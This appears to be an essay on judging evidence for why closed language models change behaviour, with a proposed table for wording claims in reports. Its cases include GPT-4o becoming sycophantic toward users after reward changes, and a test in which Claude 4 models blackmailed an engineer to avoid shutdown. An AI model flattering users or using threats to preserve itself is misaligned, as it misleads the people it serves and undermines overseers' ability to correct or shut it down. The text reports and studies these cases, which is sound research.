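After GPT-4o became sycophantic in April 2025, an OpenAI employee said that the system message at launch had caused unintended behavior. Willison (2025) then compared leaked prompts in *A comparison of ChatGPT/GPT-4o's previous and current system prompts* and singled out an instruction to match the user's "vibe". OpenAI later confirmed that this phrase wasn't the cause, and Willison added a correction. The replacement prompt was a temporary measure while the company restored the old model. The fact that a new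 prompt reduces a trait is therefore poor evidence that an earlier prompt created it.

Goedecke posted a better guess in *Sycophancy is the first LLM "dark pattern"* a day before OpenAI's first explanation. Goedecke blamed reinforcement learning that rewards a model for thumbs-up ratings, together with competition on leaderboards where users vote for the response they prefer. Another suggestion was that OpenAI had trained the model to flatter users because users disliked its memory feature's blunt descriptions of them.

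In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* (2025), OpenAI promised changes to training and system prompts. Its fuller account, on May 2, partly supported Goedecke. OpenAI had added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and believed that the combined changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Goedecke, whose original post had treated these ratings as a standard part of training, noted afterwards that OpenAI had not previously used them for reinforcement learning. So Goedecke had identified the right kind of training but hadn't anticipated what had changed. OpenAI didn't mention leaderboards, and said that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases but that it had no evidence of a broad effect.

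A strict scorer would give Goedecke partial credit and note that the guess relied mostly on a general view of how companies train chatbots. In a blind test, that guess would belong on the form the guesser fills in before seeing any outputs.

Much of OpenAI's explanation is unverified. The company calls it an early assessment and says that each change "may have played a part". It published no test that removed one change and kept the others. It also had no deployment evaluation for sycophancy at the time, so there are no published rates from before and after the update. Restoring the old model removed all the changes at once, so it can't show which of them mattered. Lambert (2025), in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, inferred from OpenAI's account that the company had trained a separate reward model to predict users' ratings. That may be right, but it isn't independent support for the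 account because it is an interpretation of it.

*Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later* collects guesses about the cause of the goblins, including human raters who liked goblin imagery, heavy reinforcement learning on coding problems, and the model's use of goblins as a safe way to reason about its own tendency to cheat. The post's tests produced very few goblins in ordinary chat. When asked ten times for a creature beginning with G, GPT-5.5 said "giraffe" every time. The post concludes that the results count against the human-feedback explanation and slightly favor a habit brought out by coding personas.

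OpenAI then traced the habit to its reward for the Nerdy personality, which tended to favor the creature words in 76.2% of the audited datasets. During training, mentions rose by nearly the same proportion with and without the Nerdy prompt, which suggests the habit had spread beyond the setting OpenAI rewarded.

The blogger Scott Alexander's guess about raters came closest. He correctly attributed the habit to a reward that training had overemphasized, although OpenAI's account doesn't mention raters' tastes. The guess that relied on new outputs did worse, probably because the habit appeared in metaphors and the probe used one-word questions, which don't elicit them. The probe also collected only ten replies, and a model that says "goblin" in a quarter of its replies would still have about a 6% chance of never saying it in ten. The evaluation platform Arena had a more suitable sample in its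 own traffic, which showed the words becoming more common across GPT models.

OpenAI's goblin account doesn't include a retraining test either. Mentions of goblins fell in GPT-5.4 Thinking when the company retired the Nerdy personality, but that was a product change and doesn't test the reward's effect on the weights. The company also removed the reward signal and filtered creature words out of its training data, but the account doesn't compare models trained with and without those two changes, which would be much stronger evidence.

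Anthropic did publish retraining experiments for another trait. In a fictional test scenario, Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, started with three possible explanations, which shows how open the question was even for people with full access:

1. Training meant to make Claude helpful and harmless had accidentally rewarded the behavior.
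2. The behavior had generalized badly from some other part of training, such as training for capabilities.
3. Safety training had not covered situations like this one, so the model fell back on expectations from pretraining about how an AI behaves.

They now think the third explanation accounts for most of the behavior. Nearly all of the relevant safety training was ordinary chat, but in the scenario the model acted through tools. In their experiments, training on documents about Claude's principles and on stories of well-behaved AIs lowered the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. Later reinforcement learning didn't undo such gains, and alignment improved during this stage even in the baseline run, which is evidence against the first two explanations.

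This evidence is stronger than anything in OpenAI's two accounts because Kutasov and colleagues changed the training and measured the result. But the result shows only that training on good stories can reduce the behavior. To show that bad stories caused it, someone would have to pretrain a model without them. In its public summary, quoted in Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*, Anthropic goes further and says it believes the behavior originally came from internet text about evil, self-preserving AI.

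The answer also fits awkwardly into a key that lists which stage raised each trait. The closest entry would be "already in the base model, and not removed by post-training". A guess of "reinforcement learning" would be wrong, but the most useful finding for the developer was that a stage had failed to have an effect.

These cases suggest some rules for using disclosures. Each entry should record whether the developer offered only a statement, a comparison of its own data, or a retraining experiment. Guesses should count only if someone published them, with a date, before the disclosure. The scorer must also count wrong guesses, because when many people guess in public, at least one is likely to be right by luck.

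### Wording for reports

The wording of a claim about a closed model should match the evidence behind it:

| Wording | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| "Behavior changed between snapshots" | The same prompts and settings on two dated snapshots, with a difference larger than both sampling error and the drift within one snapshot |
| "The change resembles stage X in N open lineages" | All of the above, plus answer keys for the same probe, a method that beat the baseline on held-out lineages, and a closed-model rate within the range of the open ones |
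| "Stage X caused it" | Retraining from the closed model's own parent checkpoint with stage X removed or altered, repeated over enough seeds to rule out chance |

If both model snapshots are available, the researcher should query them during the same period, so that a serving change is less likely to affect only one of them. If only the consumer product is available, the researcher should claim only that the product's behavior changed. Laurenzo's audit of Claude Code could support that claim, but not one about the model's weights.

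The second wording should also give the number of lineages tested, because a match in three open lineages is weaker evidence if the researcher tested thirty than if they tested only three. If a closed model began inventing more citations between two snapshots, and its rates and the method met the conditions in the table, a fair report could say, "The change resembles the effect of SFT in all three open lineages tested, which come from two base models and have 8 to 70 billion parameters." The report should also list the other explanations the researcher checked, such as a new system prompt or a different reasoning setting, and say which explanations remain possible.

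Outsiders normally can't justify the third wording because they have neither the parent checkpoint nor the training data. If the developer has published an explanation, outsiders can attribute the claim to the developer and describe its basis, as in "OpenAI attributes the goblins to a personality reward, based on an audit of its training outputs." Otherwise, they should report only a resemblance, however well the guesser did on open models.
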